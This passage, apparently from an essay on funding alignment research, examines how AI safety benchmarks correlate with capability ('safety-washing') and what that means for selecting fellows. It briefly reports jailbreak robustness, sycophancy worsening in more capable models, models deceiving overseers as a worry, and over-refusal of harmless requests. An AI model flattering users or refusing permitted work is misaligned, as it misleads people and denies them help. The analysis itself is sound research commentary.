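| Alignment | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Alignment | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Bias | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −37.3% |
| Bias | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Bias | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Bias | BBQ, questions with a clear answer | 76.8% |
| Robustness of language models | Older text-based tests (three) | 45.8% to 81.5% |
| Robustness of language models | Jailbreaks (three kinds) | −42.8% to −28.4% |
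| Robustness of image classifiers | Naturally difficult images | 97.9% |
| Robustness of image classifiers | Deliberate small changes to images | −41.8% |
| Calibration of language models | Brier score | 95.5% |
| Calibration of language models | RMS calibration error | 20.1% |

The rows on image classifiers and calibration use accuracy on a standard test instead of the combined capability score. Jailbreaks are prompts meant to get a model to ignore its safeguards.

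The design of the tests explains the alignment results. In MT-Bench, a language model grades answers to 80 multi-turn questions. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public choose the better of two anonymous answers. People like correct and useful answers, and more capable models give more of them. The results for training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, were almost the same (79.8% and 61.5%), so a company could probably climb both rankings by spending more on training.

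Whether a benchmark measures safety can depend on which version of it is used. BBQ's ambiguous questions test whether a model falls back on stereotypes when the text gives no answer. Its designers also included questions that the text does answer, for comparison, but Ren and colleagues found that developers, including Google DeepMind, reported results on those questions as safety metrics.

Calibration best illustrates how safety-washing can happen by accident. Suppose one model assigns 70% confidence to each answer and is right 70% of the time, while another assigns 95% and is right 95% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, on which lower is better, is the sum of calibration error and remaining uncertainty. The remaining uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for the first model and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for the second. Someone who reported only the Brier score could therefore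 announce a large improvement in calibration when only accuracy had improved. RMS calibration error, which measures only the gap between confidence and accuracy, is zero for both models.

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated strongly with capability. These included TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions (a correlation of 81.2%), and ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge that Hendrycks had helped create (82.2%). Sycophancy, a model's tendency to repeat a user's preferred answer, got worse in more capable models (−66.8%).

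### Objections and later studies

Developers who can afford more training may also spend more on tuning their chatbots to please users. That would raise the correlation for MT-Bench even if general ability didn't contribute to the better scores. But Ren and colleagues also found a correlation of 64.2% among base models, which developers haven't yet tuned for conversation, so tuning is unlikely to explain the whole correlation.

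The figures are less precise than they look. If the 26 models were independent and all had scores, a standard approximation would give a range of about 57% to 90% for MT-Bench and 31% to 81% for Chatbot Arena. Models from the same company aren't really independent, so the true uncertainty is larger.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how unstable such results can be. The researchers tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on benchmarks for AI agents. In one of these, R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' actions and decides which are unsafe. When the score counted correct answers on both safe and unsafe records, its correlation with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 0.71. When it counted only correct answers on safe records, the correlation was 0.16, but it had been 0.85 among the first nine models tested.

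The broader finding has held up better. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and used 48 of the benchmarks for most of their analysis. Model rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability than to other tests of the same safety concept, though for privacy and unsafe behaviour the relationship with capability was negative. Accuracy on BBQ, a bias test, correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, and it was often the only bias result reported for recent commercial releases. The general pattern was similar for models released before and after October 2024, which matters because the models Ren tested are now old.

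Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks with the same safety label often disagreed with one another. For example, two tests of refusal (whether a model turns down harmful requests) could rank the same models quite differently. When they separated benchmarks graded by another language model from the rest, sharing that grading method predicted agreement between two benchmarks, but sharing a concept did not. A concept like bias may include several unrelated things, so they don't conclude that the tests are badly made.

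*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) also found that, across 134 models, eight safety benchmarks appeared to measure three separate abilities. A single ability accounted for 47% of the variation, compared with 77% for three. Anyone who claims that a model has become "safer" therefore needs to specify in what respect.

A low correlation with capability doesn't show that a safety score is useful, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A model that refuses every request would do very well on a test of harmful requests but be useless. Desai and colleagues found that models with higher refusal scores also tended to refuse more harmless requests. Wang and colleagues calculated that a program answering "unsafe" every time would score 0.690 on R-Judge's headline measure, higher than five of the 21 real models with valid results. A company could advertise such a score without having made its model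 safer or more capable.

Ren and colleagues did not have enough evidence to conclude that alignment theory, the attempt to derive research problems from arguments about future risks, is counterproductive. Their alignment benchmarks measured which answers people prefer, while theorists mostly worry about powerful systems that deceive their overseers or pursue the wrong goal. A good MT-Bench score is weak evidence against either. The study also left out interpretability and anomaly detection because neither had well-established benchmarks. Its results are good evidence against using certain tests to measure alignment, but they can't show that alignment research is a mistake.

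### What this means for choosing students

"Alignment" is the right label for a strict fellowship, but a student who proposes to improve alignment and measure her progress with MT-Bench could write a thesis that amounts to making chatbots better at answering questions. Because a strict label doesn't prevent safety-washing, selectors need to look at how the student will measure success. FLI's full definition is more useful than the label because it gives selectors a reason to ask how a higher MT-Bench score would make an existential catastrophe less likely.

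Of the three invented applicants from earlier, Ruth would find it easiest to pass off general progress as safety progress, even though her question is the most relevant. Lena defends image classifiers against deliberate changes, and Ren's results suggest that progress on this is fairly separate from general ability. Tom's tests of lending software resemble Discrim-Eval, which includes decisions about loans and also had a low correlation with general ability. Ruth's question has no established benchmark. If a selector pressed her for something measurable, she might choose TruthfulQA, which researchers often use in experiments on deception, and end up with a project that mostly tracks capability. This does not make Lena's or Tom's work more valuable for preventing catastrophe.

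The correlations are calculated across different models, whereas a student usually tries to improve one. If she keeps the same model and trains it to express doubt when it should, even the Brier score may be a reasonable measure, because accuracy stays about the same. A funder could therefore ask applicants to test their methods on a fixed model and report what happens to its general abilities. Ren and colleagues are sceptical of such norms because researchers have abandoned them before. Early studies of robustness to corrupted images used measures that controlled for general ability, but later researchers gradually returned to measures that didn't. A funder that reviews its fellows every year is better placed to enforce such a norm than a whole field is.

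In reply to Scholl's post, Hendrycks suggested a written safeguard, the existential-risk questionnaire he had designed with Mazeika. Another commenter compared it to the safety forms that psychology students fill in just before a deadline, and thought that almost any AI paper could qualify in some remote way. The commenter feared that the forms would increase safety-washing by pushing people with nothing to say about safety to claim that their work helped. A defender of the questionnaire replied that researchers already make such claims to funders in conversation, and that putting them in writing at least gives critics something specific to attack. The defender would require the questionnaire only when researchers claim that a paper is about safety or seek safety funding for it. Under a broad rule, this requirement would extend to students who had been content to call their work ordinary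 machine learning.
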